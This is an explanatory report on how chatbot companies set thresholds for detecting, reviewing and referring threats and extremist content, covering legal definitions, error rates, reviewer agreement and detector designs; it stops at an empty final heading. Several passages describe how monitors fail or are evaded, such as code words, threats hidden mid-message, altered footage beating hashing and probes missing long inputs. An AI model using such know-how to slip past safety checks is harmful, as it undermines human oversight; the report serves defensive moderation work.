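# Thresholds and transparency in moderating threats and extremist content in conversational AI

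## What a moderation threshold decides

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic monitor chatbot conversations for signs of violence and extremism and act on some of what they find. A moderation threshold is the score, or the set of facts, at which a system or a company takes a given action, from withholding an answer to calling the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account without telling the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). In September 2026 deputies in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported messages to Claude in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026).

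Given the same evidence, a company that sets a higher threshold for calling the police will send officers to fewer people who meant nothing by what they typed, but it will also fail to report more people who go on to kill. Tumbler Ridge was a failure to report, at least in hindsight, though that doesn't mean a call in June would have prevented the shooting. It is unclear whether the Florida arrest was a false alarm. The woman later said that she uses AI like a "diary", but she had also written that she had a new gun, and a felony charge doesn't establish what she intended.

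### The layers of a chatbot service

Several layers of moderation lie between a user's message and a police officer, and the innermost is the model's own trained behaviour. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides safety work into four steps: pre-training, in which the model learns patterns; post-training, in which it learns to turn them into helpful answers; testing before release; and monitoring afterwards. The first three steps, completed before anyone uses the model, produce a model that refuses some requests, answers others and gives limited answers to many in between. This behaviour contains a threshold, but no engineer set it as a number, and the company can locate it only by giving the model requests and seeing where refusals begin.

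Automated checks screen the model's input and output. A classifier, a model that assigns text to a category and usually gives it a score, can check the user's message before the chatbot answers, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. Together, these checks form the detector, and its mark on a message or conversation is a flag. The detector described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) combines classifiers with reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. The threshold for an automated check is often a number. For example, a classifier might score a message 0.3 for violent threats, and someone must have decided whether 0.3 is enough to flag it.

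Automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it, so trained staff at OpenAI review the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer examination or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, the company disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

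A company can act on an account without waiting for a reviewer, though. Under changes OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the user's account if their chats keep ending that way, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

The outermost layer is referral, in which a company notifies the police about a user's conversation without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a warrant. Police who bring a warrant already suspect someone, whereas in a referral the suspicion begins with the company, which finds the conversation by its own criteria. OpenAI first investigates a small subset of cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police when it sees an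 "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Some notices go to people other than the police. Since July 2026, for instance, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

Most of this detail comes from OpenAI because it has published the most. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six US companies and found that only OpenAI stated that people decide whether to refer a case. Other companies may well do the same without saying so. The arrest report in the Florida case describes a human review team at Anthropic. The general order of the layers is probably common across large services, but nobody outside the companies can confirm how each one arranges them.

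### Why the thresholds differ

Each layer needs its own threshold because the consequences of crossing it differ from layer to layer. Cheon and colleagues describe what changes at each stage. At detection, the company starts using the text to look for risk as well as to produce an answer. At review, a person reads it. At referral, the police receive some or all of the conversation and perhaps account information, and prosecutors may later use it in court.

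Each step is harder to undo than the last. A reviewer who reads a harmless conversation and dismisses it has intruded on the user's privacy, but nothing further happens. A wrongly banned user loses an account but can ask for it back, while a wrongly referred user may go to jail. It is therefore reasonable for a company to set a low threshold of suspicion for review and a high one for referral.

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI detected the Tumbler Ridge account, and reviewers decided that it broke the usage policy but did not warrant referral, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has since relaxed its referral criteria, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today, so the change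 in threshold alone would alter the outcome for the same messages.

O'Leary also promised to reassess the thresholds in the automated systems periodically. This is separate from relaxing the referral criteria, and a company could easily do one and neglect the other. Relaxed referral criteria have no effect on conversations that no reviewer has opened.

### Output, user text and user conduct

Arguments about chatbot moderation often slide between three different objects: what the model writes, what the user writes, and what the user may do.

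A company can judge the model's output without judging the user. For example, Constantin reported that under OpenAI's new limits on detail about past mass attacks, ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, even if the information is available elsewhere. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to guess the user's intent, but a historian gets the same limited answer as a would-be attacker.

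A user's message can break a policy regardless of the model's reply. A request for help with an attack is alarming even if the model refuses it, but a check on output alone would miss the request. A bland question can also draw out a dangerous answer, which a check on input alone would miss.

User conduct happens outside the chat, so judging it means predicting what a person will do from text that can mislead in both directions. People write violent fiction and vent rage they will never act on, while someone with a real plan may never type the target or the date. OpenAI gives the second problem as its reason for keeping its referral criteria flexible. Even a classifier that recognises violent language very accurately is not a predictor of violence. With the Tumbler Ridge account, the detector classified the text correctly, but the staff who read it misjudged the person, as later events showed.

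*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) recounts a Brazilian case that shows why the distinction can matter to a defendant. OpenAI passed information about a farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The accusation is that for two months he talked to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. He denies guilt, and he spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer argues that investigators received only his queries and none of ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, they lacked the output that prompted some of his messages. A message such as "yes, and then what?" could belong to a plan or to a story, and ChatGPT's replies may be the only way to tell which. OpenAI linked to a report of this case to support its statement that referrals are disrupting violent plots.

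### How a chat differs from a public post

Much of content moderation practice developed on social networks, where moderators judge posts. A post can do harm as soon as people read it, by frightening the person it threatens or drawing someone into a movement, and taking it down stops that. A private chat has no audience, so deleting it protects nobody. Harm to other people can come only from the model's answer or from what the user does later. The lack of an audience may also matter in court because, as Cheon and colleagues note, some threat laws presuppose that another person received the threat or could have seen it.

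Readers of a social network report posts that worry them, and their reports catch some of what the automated systems miss. In a chat with an AI, the person under threat does not know that the conversation exists. Unless the user shows it to someone, only the automated detector can flag it, and the company has no steady flow of complaints to help it find what the detector missed.

Chats are also long, and OpenAI observes that a message may seem harmless alone but form part of a worrying pattern within a conversation or across several. Context can clear a user too. A message that reads like a confession may be for a crime novel that the user asked for help with at the start of the chat. A threshold that suits a detector scoring single messages therefore may not suit one scoring whole conversations.

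A forum moderator can leave a post up, restrict it or remove it, but a chatbot can also reply. Its reply can supply the missing step in a plan or feed a grievance, but it can also slow the conversation down and point the user towards help. The company therefore has a mild response available long before a ban, but it is also responsible for what the chatbot says.

Cheon and colleagues compare chatbot conversations with posts, confidential counselling and private communications such as email. Counselling, like a chat, draws out dangerous thoughts, but a counsellor owes a professional duty of confidentiality and a chatbot company does not. Email, like a chat, is private and sits on a provider's servers, but it goes to another person. The choice of comparison raises or lowers the referral threshold, because companies police posts under their own rules, while counselling norms generally require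 confidentiality unless the danger is serious and, often, imminent.

Cheon and colleagues side mainly with counselling and private communications, and start from the principle that a company should use conversations only to produce answers unless it can justify further use. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice, not a finding about what users expect. Someone who starts from the fact that the company already stores and scans every chat could reasonably choose a lower threshold.

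### Counting the errors

Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful, and flags 48 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The 40 harmless conversations that the detector flagged are false positives, and the 2 harmful ones it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 8 of 48, or about 17%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 40 of 990, or about 4%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%.

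It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with precision, which makes a detector look much better than it is. The detector in the table flags only 4% of harmless conversations, yet five out of every six of its flags are wrong because there are 99 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. This detector is right 958 times in 1,000, but one that never flagged anything would be right 990 times.

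If the threshold is raised so that the detector flags only 5 harmful conversations and 5 harmless ones, precision rises to 50% and recall falls to 50%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a review, the lower threshold is probably better, since staff read 38 more conversations and find 3 more harmful ones. If each flag sent a police car, the lower threshold would produce 40 wrong visits and 8 right ones, which would be hard to defend.

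A service with more than one layer of moderation can keep the low threshold for review and apply a stricter one afterwards. If reviewers receive all 48 flagged conversations and refer 5 of the 8 harmful ones and 1 of the 40 harmless ones, precision at referral is 5 of 6, or 83%. Recall over the whole process is 5 of 10, because the detector flags 80% of the harmful conversations and the reviewers refer 62.5% of those. Even careful reviewers cannot recover the 2 harmful conversations that the detector missed.

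The example uses a 1% base rate to keep the counting easy. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 2%.

The table also assumes that someone knows which 10 conversations are harmful, and how they could know depends on what is being judged. An expert can read an output and judge whether it would help an attacker, and a reviewer can compare a user's message with the policy. Judging conduct requires knowing what the user was going to do, and a successful intervention can destroy the evidence, because an attack that the police prevented may look much the same afterwards as one that was never coming. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo points out that the company did not give the number of conversations behind them or the number that led to arrests or charges. Without those figures,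 nobody outside the company can estimate its precision or recall.

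## Writing definitions of threats and extremist content

Reviewers must agree on which conversations are harmful before anyone can count a detector's errors, and a rule against "threatening content" is too vague to produce that agreement. If a user writes that he could strangle his boss, one reviewer will apply the rule and another will see an ordinary complaint about work, and both readings fit the rule. Reviewers are more likely to agree if the policy replaces "threatening" with questions they can answer from the conversation, such as who is speaking and whom they say they will hurt.

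### The elements of a threat

A threat has up to six elements: speaker, target, harm, conditionality, means and timing. The speaker is the person whose intention the words express. This may be the user, a character in the user's story or someone the user is quoting. "He says he'll kill me if I leave" contains the words of a threat, but the user is the target and may need help. The target need not be named, since "everyone at my old school" identifies a place and the people in it. Harm here means death or physical injury, so a promise to sue someone or ruin their career is not a threat under this definition.

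Conditionality covers whether the speaker makes the harm depend on an event, and whether that event could really happen. Means covers the weapon or method and the speaker's access to it. Timing may be a date or an occasion, such as a court hearing.

A working definition needs only a speaker, a target and a harm. A message states an intent to harm if the user, speaking for themselves, writes that they will physically injure a real person or group. The other elements help a reviewer judge how serious and urgent the statement is, but a reviewer shouldn't dismiss it because they are missing. OpenAI's relaxed referral criteria follow the same principle. None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied says in its public documents that the target must be identifiable.

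Reviewers should mark each element of the definition as present, absent or unclear and note the words they relied on. If two reviewers reach different verdicts, a supervisor can see whether they disagreed about the speaker or the harm and rewrite that part of the policy.

### Making a threat and posing one

Psychologists, police and others who work in threat assessment try to identify people preparing an attack. They distinguish making a threat, which takes only words, from posing one, which means moving towards violence. Many people who make threats never pose one, and some attackers never threaten anybody. The *Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative*, a 2002 study of 37 school attacks by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, found that only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly beforehand. In most cases, though, somebody else knew that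 the attacker was considering or planning something.

That 17% is a good reason not to base the whole policy on stated intent. A second definition should cover signs of preparation, such as getting a weapon or studying a target's routine, whether or not the user states any intent. The figure doesn't estimate how many attackers a chatbot company could find, because someone who would never warn a victim might still tell a friend or a chatbot.

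Chatbots also need a rule for requests for help writing threats. For example, a user might ask for a message telling his landlord that he knows where the landlord's children go to school. The user may have no plan to hurt them, but the message would still frighten the landlord if he sent it.

### The American test for a true threat

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government may punish but doesn't bind private companies, so a company can define threats more broadly than the courts do. Legal cases about threats are still useful because judges have had to decide which facts distinguish a threat from other speech.

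In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of an 18-year-old who said at a political rally that he would refuse to report for the draft, and that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president. The Court reversed the conviction, calling the remark political hyperbole given its context, its conditional form and the reaction of the listeners, who laughed, according to his lawyer. The First Amendment Encyclopedia explains that courts now use these three considerations as "the Watts factors". The listeners' reaction is of little use in a chatbot conversation, because the only listener is a model and its reply is poor evidence of how a person would have taken the words.

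In *Virginia v. Black*, a 2003 case about cross burning, the U.S. Supreme Court described a true threat as a statement meant to seriously convey that the speaker will unlawfully attack a particular person or group. The speaker need not intend to carry out the attack. The Court gave three reasons for letting states ban such statements: they cause fear, the fear disrupts lives, and the violence may actually happen. Only the last reason applies to words that no potential victim will see. Four justices also objected to a provision that let a jury infer an intent to intimidate from the burning cross alone, because it ignored the context. A moderation rule that treats a slogan or symbol as proof of intent also ignores context.

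Context can also make words threatening when they wouldn't be on their own. Georgetown Law's *True Threats Guidance* (2024) cites a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court held that "WANTED" posters featuring abortion doctors were true threats, because other doctors had been murdered after appearing on similar posters. A classifier given only the posters' text could easily have missed the threat.

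In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court settled what mental state prosecutors must prove to convict someone of making threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, creating a new account each time she blocked him. Some were banal, but one told her to die. Colorado's courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court ruled that the state must also prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. The Court accepted that this would make some dangerous speech harder to prosecute, because the reasonable-person test alone would deter people from saying things that are not threats.

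Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate opinion reproduced by FindLaw, thought recklessness was too low a standard for threat prosecutions in general. She worried that a high school student could go to prison for sending someone violent song lyrics, and that outsiders could misread the way religious and cultural minorities speak. A company's reviewers can also misread speech, and they usually know less about the speaker than a jury does.

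### Words typed only to a chatbot

It is an open question whether a person can threaten anyone by typing to a machine, and the answer may depend on a law's exact wording. The 2011 version of Florida's law on written threats, quoted in a court opinion published by Justia, applied to someone who wrote a threat and sent it "to any person". A Florida appeal court applied that law to a man who had posted threats on his own Facebook page, reasoning that by posting them he had sent them to all his Facebook friends. The court added that if he had wanted only to put his thoughts into writing, he could have used "a private journal, diary" or something else that other people could not read (Insurance Journal, 2013).

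Legislators later widened the law. By 2020 it also covered threats of a mass shooting or terrorism made in any way that would let another person see them, as the Florida Third District Court of Appeal explained. The current wording, in the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024), makes it a felony to "send, post, or transmit" a threat to kill or injure someone, or a threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person".

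A prosecutor can argue that a chatbot user transmits text to a company whose staff may read it, and that the statute does not require anyone to have read it. The target does not have to receive the threat either. Sotomayor observed that a true threat "need not even be communicated to the subject", and nothing suggests that President Johnson, the target in *Watts*, was at the rally.

The defence can reply that the statute still requires a threat. In *Counterman*, the Court said that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person on the other end. A chatbot isn't a person, and although company staff may read the conversation, the user did not address them. If it were enough that staff could read the words, a note in online storage might be a felony too, which seems far from what the legislators intended.

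Prosecutors also face the obstacle of proving the defendant's state of mind. According to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, a Florida court in *T.R.W. v. State* (2023) required proof that the defendant sent the message to make a threat or knew that the reader would see it as one. The Supreme Court later set a lower constitutional minimum, recklessness. A user who believes that no human will read the chat is unlikely to have had the purpose or knowledge that the Florida court required, though publicity about referrals will make that belief harder to claim.

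The 2013 court's diary example helps both sides. The woman Anthropic reported, who now faces a written-threats charge, compared her use of AI to a diary, but other people could read what she wrote. Cheon and colleagues conclude that whether text written only to an AI satisfies such laws requires a separate legal judgment. The prosecution's argument looks stronger on whether the text "may be viewed" than on whether the user made a threat at all.

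If a company's policy uses "stated intent to harm" for what users tell the chatbot and reserves "threat" for messages meant to reach another person, reviewers can apply both definitions without waiting for courts to settle a disputed point of criminal law.

### Defining extremist content by organisation or by type

Extremist content raises a different problem, because much of it threatens nobody in particular. A company can define it by reference to a list of organisations, such as the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. The main advantage of a list is that two reviewers who look up the same name will get the same answer. But the man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 acted alone, so a rule about listed groups would not cover praise for him. The State Department's list also excludes domestic American groups by design. A rule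 based on the list can also catch too much if reviewers treat any mention of a listed group as support. Hezbollah is on the list and also holds seats in Lebanon's parliament, so an ordinary question about a Lebanese election may involve it.

The alternative is to define the content by type. The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online covers material that incites terrorist offences, including by glorifying them, and material that solicits people to commit them or join in a terrorist group's activities. It also covers instruction in weapons or methods for committing such offences, and threats to commit them. The regulation exempts material disseminated to the public for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism, and requires an assessment of the material's true purpose. Its rules, including a duty to inform authorities of imminent threats to life,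 apply to content that hosting services make available to the public, so for a private chat its definition is mainly a model to borrow.

The EU defines incitement much more broadly than the United States does. US law removes protection from incitement only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, a rule that the Supreme Court restated in *Counterman*. A poem praising an attack that happened ten years ago would normally be legal in the United States but could count as glorification under the EU definition. A company with users in both places has to choose between the two definitions, and it also needs to define "praise". Reviewers could count a text as praise if it presents an attack or attacker as admirable or as an example to follow, but not if it only explains why an attacker won admirers.

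Definitions by type miss help that looks innocent, where the identity of the organisation matters more than the wording. Someone designing a donation page for a violent group may never mention violence, and a recruiter's first message may simply be friendly.

Companies' public policies are too short to settle such cases. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" and separately prohibit threats and intimidation, but they do not define these terms. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibits inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism and terrorism, and also supporting organisations or individuals associated with them. It therefore combines the two approaches, though it names no organisations and does not define "associated with". Reviewers at both companies probably have longer internal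 guidance.

It is probably best to define prohibited content by type, including material support for listed organisations, and otherwise treat the list as evidence. The EU regulation takes a similar approach in its preamble, which makes a link to a listed group an important factor when assessors judge a text.

### Eight examples

The verdicts below cover only whether the conversation meets one of the working definitions above. How the chatbot should reply is a separate decision.

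| Conversation | Verdict | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist wants a speech in which the villain vows to destroy a city | Neither a threat nor extremist content, because the speaker is fictional | The villain's target is the user's real neighbour, or the user drops the story and wants a speech to post |
| A student wants an essay on why a fascist movement attracted recruits in the 1930s | Not extremist content, because it explains the appeal without endorsing it | The user asks for a version that would attract recruits to a movement today |
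| "I could strangle my boss" | Not stated intent, because it is a common figure of speech | The user returns to it for days, mentions a weapon or asks about the boss's routine |
| A teacher wants a sample recruitment post for pupils to take apart | Not extremist content if the post is for an invented group and includes notes on its techniques | The post is for a real group, has no notes and is ready to publish |
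| A user wants a full translation of an attacker's manifesto | Extremist content, because the translation would carry the incitement to new readers | The user wants a summary or short passages for analysis, or has shown that the work is for a court |
| "If this printer jams again I'm blowing up the building lol" | Not stated intent, because the trigger is absurd and nothing else supports it | The user has a grievance against people there, or asks when the building is full |
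| "If she gets custody, I'll kill her" | Stated intent, with a real target and a condition that could come true | The user is quoting someone else, or the line is from a script |
| A user asks about the same past attackers in dozens of chats over several weeks | Neither stated intent nor extremist content, but a reason to look for signs of preparation | The user identifies with the attackers or is getting a weapon; or the user is making a documentary |

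The statements in the custody example and *Watts* are both conditional, but Watts's condition was induction into the army, which he had vowed would never happen, whereas a family court may decide custody next week. A policy that excused every conditional statement would excuse the custody statement, along with most blackmail.

A historian and an admirer would receive the same translation of the manifesto, and a chatbot usually can't verify which of them is asking. The EU exemption relies on an assessor who can look into the true purpose. A company that can't do this has to decide based on the output, so its definition will lead to refusals for some genuine researchers.

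Repeated interest in past attackers is the hardest case, because no single message breaks a rule. Students, journalists and true crime fans also read about these attackers. Reviewers should look for a change from curiosity to identification, such as when a user starts to describe an attacker as similar to himself. Even that is weak evidence without signs of preparation, and two careful reviewers could well disagree about it.

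### How often reviewers agree

When harmful content is rare, the share of cases on which two reviewers agree is misleading. Suppose two reviewers each flag 50 of the same 1,000 chats, including 30 that both flag. They agree on 960 chats, or 96%, but 930 of those are chats that neither flagged. Of the 70 chats that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only 30.

Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each flagged 5% of chats at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 96% gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

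Published rates of agreement between annotators on hateful and extremist text tend to be moderate at best. For *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018), annotators labeled sentences from the forum Stormfront as hateful or not. They agreed on about 91% of sentences, with a kappa of roughly 0.6. For conversations with chatbots, *WildGuard* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reported a kappa of about 0.55 on whether a user's prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the model's response was. WildGuard used a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and its examples covered many kinds of harm besides violence.

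A written definition alone may not produce consistent decisions. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2016) asked two groups of internet users to judge posts about refugees and showed only one group a definition of hate speech. The definition moved people's opinions towards it but did not make their judgements more reliable. Agreement stayed between 0.18 and 0.29 on a scale similar to kappa. The participants were untrained volunteers, and trained reviewers should do better.

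Reviewers probably agree more often when the questions are narrower. In Cheon and colleagues' study, three evaluators read company referral policies and were initially unanimous on 40 of 48 judgements (83%). In the final round, they were unanimous for all six companies on whether the policy required imminence or an identifiable target, but for only four on how it treated severity. They were labelling policy documents rather than conversations, so the 83% doesn't measure how reliably anyone recognises a threat. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers will find it easier to agree on whether a user named a target than on how serious the danger is.

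None of these figures comes from the private conversations that companies review, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published agreement rates for their own staff. A company can measure its own rate by having two reviewers label the same sample independently. The sample should include plenty of borderline cases, because a random one would consist almost entirely of harmless chats. The company should calculate agreement for each element as well as for the final verdict. If reviewers agree about targets but not about speakers, for example, the rules on fiction and quotation need more work.

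## Building and testing the detector

If reviewers label conversations consistently, the company can use their labels to train and test a detector. The detector largely determines which conversations staff see. Most large services probably combine several of the designs below.

| Design | Input | Output | Speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | One message | Match or no match | Almost instant | Flags quotations and jokes; misses new wording |
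| Hash-matching | A file or block of text | Match with a known item, or none | Almost instant | Misses anything that is not in the database |
| Classifier | Usually one message | A score for each category | Fast | Confuses a violent subject with violent intent |
| Guard model with fixed categories | A prompt, a reply or both | A category, sometimes with a score | Slower, since it is itself a language model | Fails on text unlike its training data |
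| Reasoning model | A written policy and a conversation | A verdict with reasons | Slowest | Overlooks exceptions; takes quoted words for the user's own |
| Probe | The chatbot's internal activity | A score, sometimes for every word | Almost no added delay | Misses short harmful passages in very long inputs, or flags too many harmless ones |

The table is ordered from cheapest to most expensive, except for probes, which cost very little to run but need access to the chatbot model's internals.

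### Word lists and known files

A word list flags any message that contains a listed word or fits a pattern, such as "I will kill" followed closely by "you". Reviewers can see which word or pattern triggered a flag. But the list flags the same words whether they come from the user, a character in a story or a news report that the user pasted in.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, used a word list to search 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from people trying out and comparing chatbots. They were studying users who mistreat chatbots, so their threat category covers threats against the AI, such as "shut up or I'll delete you", not threats against people. The category's patterns also match "shut up" or "I hate you" alone. A language model checked 73 of the threat flags and accepted 36 (49%) as genuine.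 It also checked 76 flags for hatred of identity groups and accepted 1.

The researchers tried to exclude pasted text by ignoring the middle of long messages. In a message of more than 800 characters, a match counted only if it fell in the first 400 characters or the last 200. This rule cut threat flags by 24.9%. The study doesn't report precision for the removed flags, so some of them may have been genuine. A company looking for threats against people could try a similar rule, but it would have to measure the effect itself. Because a user could hide a real threat in the middle of a long message, it would be safer to run a stronger check on that part than to skip it.

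People also learn to avoid listed words. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected about 2 million messages between players on the gaming platform. After the filter masked their messages, players used code words and odd spellings, or split a phrase over several lines.

Hash-matching looks for the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known files. With a cryptographic hash, even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different fingerprint. According to Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, companies have therefore tended to use perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar fingerprints. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit through which technology companies share hashes, had 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in its database in 2024, according to its *Annual and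 Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

Matching does little to detect newly generated text because it needs an earlier copy. When a chatbot writes a recruitment post, the sentences are new, so their hash isn't in any database. A paraphrase or translation of a known manifesto also has a different hash from the original, and Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, reports that extremists have used AI to translate manifestos. Saltman and Gilmour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe footage of the Christchurch attack with cartoon characters laid over the victims to evade detection. Matching still helps when a user uploads a known video or pastes in an unaltered manifesto. If the user asks for a translation of the manifesto, a match can identify the source even though the translation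 would match nothing.

### Classifiers and guard models

To build a classifier, engineers collect thousands of labelled examples and train a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. If the company changes its definition of praise for an attacker, it must therefore relabel examples and retrain the classifier. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, and it can be very accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its newer models that work from a written policy.

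A classifier may measure something other than what the company wants to detect. Zeng and colleagues studied conversations labeled by OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores each message in eleven categories. They examined 223 messages that the classifier had flagged for harassment or hate but their own word list had not. Only 18 were hostile to the chatbot, and most of the others asked it to produce toxic content. The classifier was probably right that the text was toxic, but its scores could not show whom the user wanted to hurt. Violence scores have the same weakness, because a thriller can score as high as a real plan.

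A guard model is a language model that judges whether another model's input or output breaks a policy. Many guard models have fixed categories. For example, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes one with separate categories for threats and intimidation, violent terrorist activities and extremist ideology. It can judge a prompt, a reply or both. Fixed categories are convenient unless they differ from the definitions of the company using the model. A "threats" category may cover both a threatening message that a user wants to send to his landlord and a statement of intent made only to the chatbot, but the company may want to treat the two differently. The full version of YuFeng-XGuard therefore also accepts written changes to its categories.

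*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested two small guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, using AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Both models scored about 1.0 on synthetic conversations, but on conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. Even the 0.997 may be too high, because the harmful and harmless conversations written by people came from different collections, and a model might partly be telling the collections apart rather than detecting harm.

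### Models that apply a written policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that takes a policy and a conversation and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A company can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the model.

The results so far are modest. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer only if it was right under all of them. The larger model passed on 46.3% of texts, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, on 52.2%. The test is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score only 48%.

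*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task, using 1,000 synthetic conversations and policies with an average of 16 to 33 rules. The model had to list exactly the rules a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model overall on the benchmark's main measure, did so in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules modified others, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. Newer models probably do better, and none of the ten subject areas was specifically threats or terrorism, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many threats a current detector would miss.

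A common error was to match a phrase without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated a quoted statement as the chatbot's own view. A threat detector that made the same mistake would classify "He says he'll kill me if I leave" as a threat by the victim. When the researchers asked the larger gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies where rules modified one another. A company could similarly ask separate questions about who the speaker is, whether the target is real and what harm the speaker describes, though it would pay for more runs of the model. It would also need clear rules. *ConsisGuard* (2026) warns that an incomplete or ambiguous policy can still lead to wrong decisions.

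The reasoning that accompanies a verdict can help a reviewer, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. Reviewers should check the verdict against the conversation itself.

Reasoning also makes a detector slower and more expensive to run. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning. Researchers are trying to reduce the delay. For example, the model in *RealGuard* (2026) reasons in internal vectors instead of written words, and a separate component writes an explanation on request.

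### Probes on the chatbot's internal activity

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. Since the chatbot computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. But a company that rents another firm's model usually can't see its activations, and so can't build a probe.

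*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini models asked to judge the same requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

Very long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of attack requests in long prompts, because a harmful sentence barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using the highest scores instead solved that problem, but one such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers settled on a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long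 harmless prompts.

Probes can also act before the chatbot finishes its reply. The one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) gives a harm score after every token. In a demonstration in *Undercurrent* (2026), a probe detected an insult in the user's prompt and stopped the chatbot after a single token of its reply. Neither probe was built for threats of violence, but cyber misuse is a useful comparison because attackers' requests look much like those of people defending a network, just as a plan for violence can look like a plot for a novel.

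### Combining checks in a cascade

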